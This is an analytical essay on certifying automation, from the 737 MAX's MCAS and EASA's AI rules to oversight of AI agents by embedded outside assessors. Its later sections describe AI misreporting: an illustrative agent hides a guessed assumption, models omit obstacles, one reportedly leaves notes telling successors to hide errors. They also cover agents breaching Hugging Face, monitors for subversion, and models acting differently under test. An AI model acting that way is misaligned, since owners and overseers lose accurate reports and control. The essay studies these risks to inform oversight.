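Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by its effect. A "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. No single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Boeing's reasoning about MCAS went roughly like this:

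1. A false activation would feel to pilots like a runaway tail motor, for which they had already memorised a procedure.
2. They would recognise it and respond correctly within about four seconds, by which time the tail would have moved about 1.1 degrees.
3. A false activation in normal flight was therefore major, not catastrophic.
4. A function whose failure is only major can rely on a single sensor.

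The engineering in step 4 depends entirely on the psychology in step 2. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The final design could complete a full activation in that time.

Boeing's simulator tests were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested unwanted movement of the tail, but not the bad sensor reading that would cause it. On the real flights, the bad reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and raised doubts about speed and altitude. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively.

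The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing had issued a bulletin about the problem, also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand, and MCAS activated again when they restored power. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew had handled the plane. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't justify Boeing's assessment, which relied on ordinary crews performing well in such a situation.

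Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing guidance on MCAS among the causes, because it made the fault harder for pilots to deal with. They also found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong but consistent with the industry's guidelines. So Boeing was following an existing convention, accepted by regulators, of assuming that pilots would respond quickly.

### Delegated certification

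American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that the manufacturer's designs comply. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The FAA has practical reasons to delegate. Its acting head told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines also had very few fatal accidents in the previous decade, when the FAA delegated heavily. But the House committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported perceiving undue pressure. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS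 to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. A regulator that knows so little about a system can't sensibly choose which work to keep for itself.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA the details of any system that changes the flight path without a crew command, including how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates findings about a critical system, it must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. The FAA also individually approves the manufacturers' employees who make findings on its behalf, and the Act forbids their managers to interfere with that work.

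Under the Act, a manufacturer could no longer lawfully withhold information from the FAA about a function like the final version of MCAS. But the FAA can validate an assumption either by comparing it with accepted guidelines or by testing it on ordinary pilots, and Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds might have passed the comparison with guidelines.

### Europe's levels of authority

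MCAS followed a fixed rule that an engineer could have explained in two sentences, and it used no machine learning. Systems that learn from data are harder to explain, even for their makers, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has been working on rules for them. Its March 2024 concept paper, a 283-page guide for companies that want approval before binding rules exist, sorts systems by how much authority they leave to people. The examples below come from EASA.

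| Level | What the system does | Example | Explanation during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Highlights nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests a diversion airport | Enough to support the person's decision |
| 2A | Acts under a person's direction | Sets up the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what it has decided or done |
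| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Virtual co-pilot beside a single human pilot | Enough for the pilot to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Acts alone unless a person overrides it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override it |
| 3B | Acts with nobody involved | Fully autonomous flight | None, as there is no user |

In both parts of Level 2 the user must be able to oversee the system and override it at any time. The MAX shows that being able to override a system doesn't ensure oversight. Pilots could override MCAS at any time, with the thumb switch or by cutting the power, but they could hardly oversee it because they had never heard of it.

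Pilots' associations object to Level 2B in particular. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told a trade magazine (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*) that rules should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper with the international pilots' federation, argues that people should keep full control in all operations. Pilots have an obvious interest in a rule that keeps two of them in every cockpit, but they would also have to notice when a virtual co-pilot was wrong, with no colleague to ask.

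EASA published its first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and took comments for three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). The proposal turns the Act's high-risk requirements into detailed specifications for aviation, but these are generic. A second proposal is meant to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still described the first as a proposal and did not list the second among its recent work. The agency also drafted a third version of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems and more kinds of AI, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026.

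Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

### What, to whom, when and in how much detail

EASA separates two kinds of explanation. Developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators need as much detail as possible about how the model works inside. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others who use the system at work need to understand a particular output well enough to act on it. EASA calls the ability to provide the second kind "operational explainability" and asks for it from Level 1B upwards.

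An explanation for users has to be clear and relevant. EASA considers it relevant if the person can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. This is a better test than the satisfaction ratings that car researchers often collect, because an explanation can fail it. The concept paper suggests six things an explanation might contain: the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the features of the situation it considered, any trade-offs between aims such as safety and cost, and the sources of its data.

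Before the flight, training gives pilots what EASA calls "latent" explainability, background knowledge that lets them work out why the system did something. During the flight, the maker has to decide whether an explanation should come before, during or after an action. A system that lowers the landing gear should announce it beforehand, because the drag changes how the aircraft flies. When there are only seconds to act, the explanation can wait until afterwards. Pilots should also be able to ask for more explanation.

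MAX pilots didn't get a latent explanation of MCAS, which the manual and training could have given them. One paragraph would have told them that this automatic function could move the tail repeatedly because of one bad sensor. A message on a screen during a stall warning could not easily have made up for that omission.

The right amount of detail depends on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and, according to EASA, the user's trust in the system. The more users trust the system, the less explanation they may want, but trust is a doubtful guide to how much they need. A pilot who trusts a system too much is the most likely to miss its mistakes, and giving that pilot less to check would make them even easier to miss.

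EASA's last requirement, stated in one sentence, is that explanations be valid. The paper suggests no way to show that they are, though it suggests methods for most of the surrounding requirements. Winikoff and colleagues found the same gap in IEEE 7001.

### A diversion, step by step

Suppose a passenger has a suspected heart attack, and the crew of an airliner must choose somewhere to land. The aircraft has a Level 1B assistant that ranks airports but has no data on hospitals. It puts airport A first, at 18 minutes' flying time, and airport B second, at 26 minutes. The nearest suitable hospital is 45 minutes by road from A and 10 minutes from B, so the passenger would reach a hospital in 63 minutes through A and 36 through B.

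An explanation such as "A is nearest, and its runway, weather and fuel margins are acceptable" would be accurate and would probably persuade a busy crew to go to the wrong airport. A statement of the goal would help more. If the screen shows "Ranked by earliest landing", a pilot has a chance of noticing that the aim should be earliest treatment. Applied to this case, EASA's advice on timing and detail might produce something like this:

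| Moment | What the pilot gets | Amount of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How the ranking works, and that it leaves out hospitals | Full, with practice on cases where the ranking is wrong |
| Normal flight | Notes on nearby airports, such as a wet runway or a closure | One or two words per airport |
| Emergency | The ranking, its goal, and any criterion that an airport barely meets | One line, with more on request |
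| After landing | Every input and output, in order | A full log for the airline and investigators |

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of a diversion assistant with 32 professional pilots. One version recommended up to three airports once an emergency had begun. Another made no recommendations but pointed out possible problems at the surrounding airports throughout the flight. A third did both, and the fourth contained no AI.

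Continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, as the crew with the heart patient needs to do. Pilots also decided faster when the assistant combined hints with recommendations. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that pilots who see a recommendation first tend to look for reasons to accept it, while pilots who already know the options can compare the recommendation with them. The hints did not always work, because events could disrupt this way of reasoning.

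The study is fairly small and covers one task. Its assistant was also easier to explain than many learned systems would be, because it scored airports against preset criteria that pilots could see and edit. It marked a criterion yellow if an airport barely met it and red if the airport failed it, so pilots could see how the scores were calculated. A neural network trained on thousands of past diversions would have no such list of criteria to display.

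EASA assumes that users of a Level 1B system need explanations to use its suggestions well. The research that Zhang and colleagues review gives mixed support for this, since explanations have often led people, including experts, to accept wrong advice. Showing users the model's confidence has worked better, provided the confidence figures are accurate. EASA asks that users learn when a system is operating in unsafe conditions, and that their training cover how to respond. EASA also says its account of how explanations affect trust is preliminary, so the requirement for explanations seems to rest more on expert judgement than on experiments with pilots.

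### The standard for learned components

Reviewers of ordinary aviation software can trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, but nobody can do this with a neural network. Under the proposed substitute, "learning assurance", the maker has to show that the training data were correct and covered the conditions the aircraft will meet, that the network works on images that weren't in its training data, and that small disturbances don't disrupt its performance.

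EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and SAE, its American counterpart for aerospace and road vehicles, set up a joint committee in 2019 to put this into a standard. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee showed the FAA, lists industry, regulators and universities as contributors. Engineers from Airbus and Thales chair the European half, according to the group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

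Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited anyone who registered to comment until mid-September. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October it still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

The first edition will leave a lot out:

- It covers only supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples. The committee expects to publish a paper on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, in mid-2027.
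- It does not cover systems that go on learning in flight. Two aircraft that left the factory identical could behave differently after a month. EASA's proposal excludes such learning too, as the UN regulation does for cars. Makers can retrain a network on the ground and submit the new version as a controlled change.
- It leaves out cybersecurity and human factors, meaning how people will work with the system. Separate reports on both are in preparation.
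- On aircraft, it stops at assurance level C, the third of five, which usually applies where a failure would be major. A network that could cause a crash by itself falls outside it.

The ceiling is sensible because statistical evidence can support only limited claims about failure rates. By the same arithmetic as for the test drones, an assessor would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours, and three billion hours to support one in a billion. Aviation relies on a disciplined process for ordinary software instead of assigning it failure rates, but the committee describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds.

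However, the ceiling protects passengers only if the maker has rated the failure correctly. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight "major" because it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A maker that assumed equally quick pilots could place a dangerous learned system under the ceiling without breaking the standard. EASA's guidance would help here, because the agency asks makers to document what they assume about users' training and skills, to consider situations in which the system malfunctions, and to involve users in testing. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

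### Cooperation without dependence

Both the MAX and ED-324 involve a regulator that relies on industry's engineers because it has too few of its own. The arrangements differ in ways that matter:

| | Delegation on the 737 MAX | Drafting ED-324 / ARP6983 |
|---|---|---|
| Task given to industry | Judge whether its own aircraft complied | Write a method for every maker |
| Pressure | One product's schedule and sales | Slower, and shared among competitors |
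| Who can object | A small FAA office, if it knew of the problem | Rival firms, regulators and outside commenters |
| Who decides | The FAA, largely on findings by Boeing's staff | Regulators, who can accept the standard, add to it or refuse it |

The last row is the most important safeguard, and there is some sign that it works. The draft standard would allow learned components in air traffic control software at one assurance level higher than EASA said in 2024 that it would accept at first, but EASA can keep its own limit whatever the committee publishes. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by David Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows the joint group as one of several sources for EASA's guidance, alongside research projects, other standards bodies and trials with companies.

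A regulator's right to refuse is of little use if it can't tell when to refuse, as the FAA couldn't with MCAS. EASA has built up its expertise partly by working with companies on real systems, and two of the worked examples in its concept paper come from joint projects with Boeing and with Daedalean, a firm that develops vision systems for aircraft. The agency's staff probably couldn't have learned the subject so early any other way. But they learned it largely from firms that will apply for approval, which makes publicly funded research, such as the EU's project on approving machine learning, especially valuable.

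Rival firms that draft a standard together are unlikely to bend it to suit one company's aircraft. They will catch each other's technical errors, but they are much less likely to challenge an assumption that suits them all. Every manufacturer benefits from assuming that pilots are quick and well trained, because this makes failures look less severe and certification cheaper. Regulators had also accepted this assumption before the MAX crashes. Joint drafting could therefore repeat the mistake even if everyone acted in good faith.

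Pilots and the researchers who test them are the obvious people to challenge such an assumption. The committee's slides don't mention pilots among its contributors, though its subgroup on human factors plans to produce guidance on users' needs. The first report is still a draft and is due for publication at the end of 2026. Until then, Europe will rely mainly on guidance from its regulator, EASA, for human factors in learned systems.

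EASA could go further than the American law by requiring any maker whose safety rating depends on a person's response to test that response on ordinary airline pilots. The pilots would have had only the training the maker proposes, and the test would include every alarm the fault would set off. As with takeover tests for cars, the maker would report the slowest responses too. Boeing could have run such a trial in its existing simulators, though it would first have had to decide what to tell the pilots about MCAS.

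## AI software agents: outside assessors where standards are missing

Unlike an airliner, which must be certified before it carries passengers, a software agent needs no certificate before it spends its owner's money. Fisher and colleagues, who wanted to certify autonomous systems much as examiners license people, noted in 2020 that there was almost no regulation specific to personal assistant agents. They suggested monitoring an assistant's transactions while it runs.

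They also distinguished a system's level of autonomy (how little supervision it needs) from its scope (how many functions it covers). A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its own schedule has a wider scope than one that only avoids furniture. Designers sometimes have to limit one to increase the other, because a system with few functions is easier to run unsupervised. Makers of personal agents have been expanding both.

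### What a personal agent can do, and who pays for its mistakes

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the owner connects, sometimes without a specific request. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

Suppose an owner asks such an agent to book two nights in Lisbon, close to a conference, for under €150 a night. The conference website is down, so the agent assumes the venue is the same as last year's. It books a non-refundable room for €276 and reports, "Your hotel is booked, at €138 a night." But the conference has moved, and the room is an hour from the new venue.

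If a software agent books a badly placed hotel room, its owner probably has to pay for it. In the United States, for example, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a valid contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The EU's new product liability rules compensate injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a badly placed room. Booking hotels isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either. The owner therefore has to rely mostly on general consumer law and the company's terms of service.

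Monitoring transactions would help with some mistakes. The owner's bank could hold every payment to a new payee until the owner approves it, which would stop many payments to fraudsters. Runtime verification usually detects a breach only after it has happened, but here the bank acts before the money moves. However, an owner who saw "€276, hotel, Lisbon" would approve the payment, because nothing in the transaction shows that the agent guessed the venue.

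### Duties for the companies behind the models

The newest AI safety laws apply to the companies that build the underlying models and target much larger harms than a wasted €276. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice with the details, which companies can rely on until a harmonised standard exists. The code lists loss of control among the main risks and calls for outside evaluators in most cases.

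California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of a single incident causing roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about these risks. They must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but the Act doesn't require them to use any.

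These duties assume that governments and the public need explanations of catastrophic risk, but they give an agent's owner nothing. However, California has already gone to court over safety, suing OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

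### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's bill

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has asked for stricter federal law. In June he asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he published five elements that any effective legislation should contain: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of other rules.

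The waiting period is the most novel element. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it would last 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend it. In a simple model where AI speeds up AI research, the first generation takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would then take about 12 months. A 75-day wait between generations would stretch that to almost three years. It would proportionally slow the later generations the most, which people would otherwise have the least time to study.

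Anthropic already bars a new model that advances the frontier from being used for research on future models for 14 days, but exempts safety work. That exemption could be hard to police, since much safety research also makes models more useful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan has no check on the officials it would empower, and that rules for the largest companies let those companies write the rules themselves. The first objection applies to any licensing body, and the usual remedy is court review. The second is weaker, because rules limited to the largest companies put no direct costs on small ones.

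Anthropic had circulated a confidential bill in Congress before the November essay. The Next Web reported in October that under this bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

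The critics have a good case on the power to block. An aircraft maker has to persuade a regulator that its design is safe, but this bill would have made the government prove that a model is dangerous, even though the company holds most of the evidence. Requiring the risk to be "imminent" would have made that harder, because a model that might help to build something dangerous next year poses no imminent risk today.

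### Standards for agents

Substantial official work on agents began in early 2026. In January, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework advising companies to limit what an agent can access before they release it, and to set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. In February, NIST, the US standards institute, started an initiative that supports industry-led standards and research on agents' security and identity. Identity here means a way for a shop or bank to tell which agent it is dealing with and whom the agent acts for. A bank would need this to monitor payments.

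OpenAI has proposed making CAISI, NIST's testing centre, the government's main body for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the obligations in OpenAI's framework depend on earlier steps that the framework doesn't state. For example, companies can't publish comparable reports about their models until somebody has decided what they should all measure.

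### Assessors inside the companies

Until standards exist, the main substitute is to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI had given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those testers mostly saw the models, not the company. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent outside team the access of an employee. The team would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. So the company's own promises would serve as the standard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

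In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears evaluators who may also work for its competitors could leak the designs, but it may share them when the stakes justify it. The six also can't share their work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

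Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models shows how this might work (METR, 2026). METR counted five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property. METR thought one of those four was only commercially sensitive, and it suggested a more precise label for the fifth. It judged that the public would not have learned much more about the risk from the redacted passages.

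Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, all of them publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Otherwise the terms vary:

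| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI must confirm what staff say in conversation, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | One training run at first | Confidential material |
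| Transluce, six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models and selected tests | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that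 it expects to deepen these relationships.

The rule on conversations looks like the most restrictive of Apollo's terms. At Cruise, more than 100 employees heard before regulators did that the car had dragged a woman. Under Apollo's terms, an assessor who learned this in conversation with an engineer could have published it only if Cruise confirmed it or other evidence, such as the video, established it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and the company has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

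### How much independence the terms allow

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter essay written before the October terms, that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that its people are too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

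The objection about staff is the easiest to address, and METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August. The objection about authority is much more serious. The FAA made the final decision on the 737 MAX, even though Boeing's own employees did most of the checking, but these agreements don't oblige a company to stop training or withdraw a model because an assessor objects. Transluce probably has the strongest internal route for raising objections, since it can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives its unredacted findings.

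Funding can also compromise an assessor's independence. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot beyond computing costs and equipment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts somewhat in its favour.

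The companies have reason to be cautious about secrets. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But when a company redacts the evidence for a conclusion, readers must rely on the assessor's judgment, so the more it redacts, the more the assessor's independence matters. OpenAI's terms are weak on both independence and evidence, because OpenAI approves the assessors' staff and can remove evidence from their reports.

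The assessors have started to write a standard for their own work. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A common format would let readers easily see that METR has much wider access at Anthropic than Transluce has at OpenAI. But AEF-1 covers the conditions of an assessment, not how safe an agent has to be.

### Testing a safety case for a frontier model

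Apollo's work is the closest of the four to reviewing a safety case. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, monitors could detect it.

The other claims depend heavily on the last one. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 sessions of internal use and find no subversion. If monitoring would have caught every attempt, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 sessions in 10,000 contain one, by the same rule used for failure-free flight hours. If it would have caught only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000, and a company running a million sessions a month could have up to 600 attempts a month without contradicting the review. The general limit is 3/(nd), where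 n is the number of sessions and d is the share of attempts that monitoring catches. If d is unknown, the reviewers cannot calculate a limit.

The calculation also assumes that models behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo's access to training data is therefore valuable because it lets a reviewer look for rewards that encouraged concealment without having to catch the model concealing something.

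Even a sound case of this kind would not cover the hotel in Lisbon. The agent there wasn't subverting anyone's controls, so its actions fall outside what a monitor for subversion is built to flag.

### What an owner needs to know

The owner needs to know what the agent did, what it could not do, what it assumed instead, and how long there is to undo it. A message such as "I couldn't open the conference website, so I used last year's venue" would have saved the €276. Complaints are poor evidence of this need, because an owner who isn't told about an obstacle has no reason to complain until the consequences appear.

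OpenAI's tests suggest that a model that behaves better does not necessarily report problems in its work more reliably. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it said they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) had already listed pretending to have finished a task among the most common failures of the company's models at the time.

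Omissions can also make a worse agent look better. Suppose 10 of every 100 bookings hit an obstacle that matters. An agent that mentions eight of these sends 92 clean reports, about 2% of which omit a problem. An agent that mentions only five sends 95 clean reports, about 5% of which omit a problem. The second agent's owner gets fewer interruptions and will probably rate it higher, much as drivers in Koo and colleagues' experiment disliked the message that went with the safest driving.

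Extra instructions are an easy remedy, but they are part of the product, not the model, so another company could build an agent on the same model without them. A regulator should therefore test the product that owners get, as NHTSA does when it tests cars bought from dealerships.

### Treating an agent's account as evidence

Several rules nearly accept a system's own account of what it did. An agent could meet the IEEE 7001 draft's requirement to answer users' "why" questions with a fluent reply that leaves out the closed website. A model's written reasoning can also omit what it did. More troubling, UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users.

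After the Hugging Face breach, three outside assessors, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their report would be easier to rely on if people had rechecked a random sample of the agents' findings and published the error rate.

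A rule for personal agents could start by treating the agent's report as an unverified claim and requiring a record that the agent cannot edit. The software that connects an agent to websites and accounts can log each attempt, including those that fail. In the Lisbon case, the log would show that the conference website never loaded and that the agent opened last year's programme instead. A log can't show everything the agent inferred, but it would contradict a report that mentioned no difficulty.

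Makers could also measure, before release, how often an agent's reports leave out problems. A tester would remove a file or block a website partway through each of several hundred tasks and count how often the agent's report mentions the problem. This is much easier than judging whether an explanation is true in general, because the tester already knows what went wrong. Agents might report more honestly when they recognise a test, so the maker should compare the result with a sample of real logs from owners who agree to share them.

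A court could also use the log if the company had to produce it. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose. Lawmakers could extend that presumption to money lost through an agent's purchases. The log would contain much of the owner's private information, including email, so the owner should normally control who reads it.
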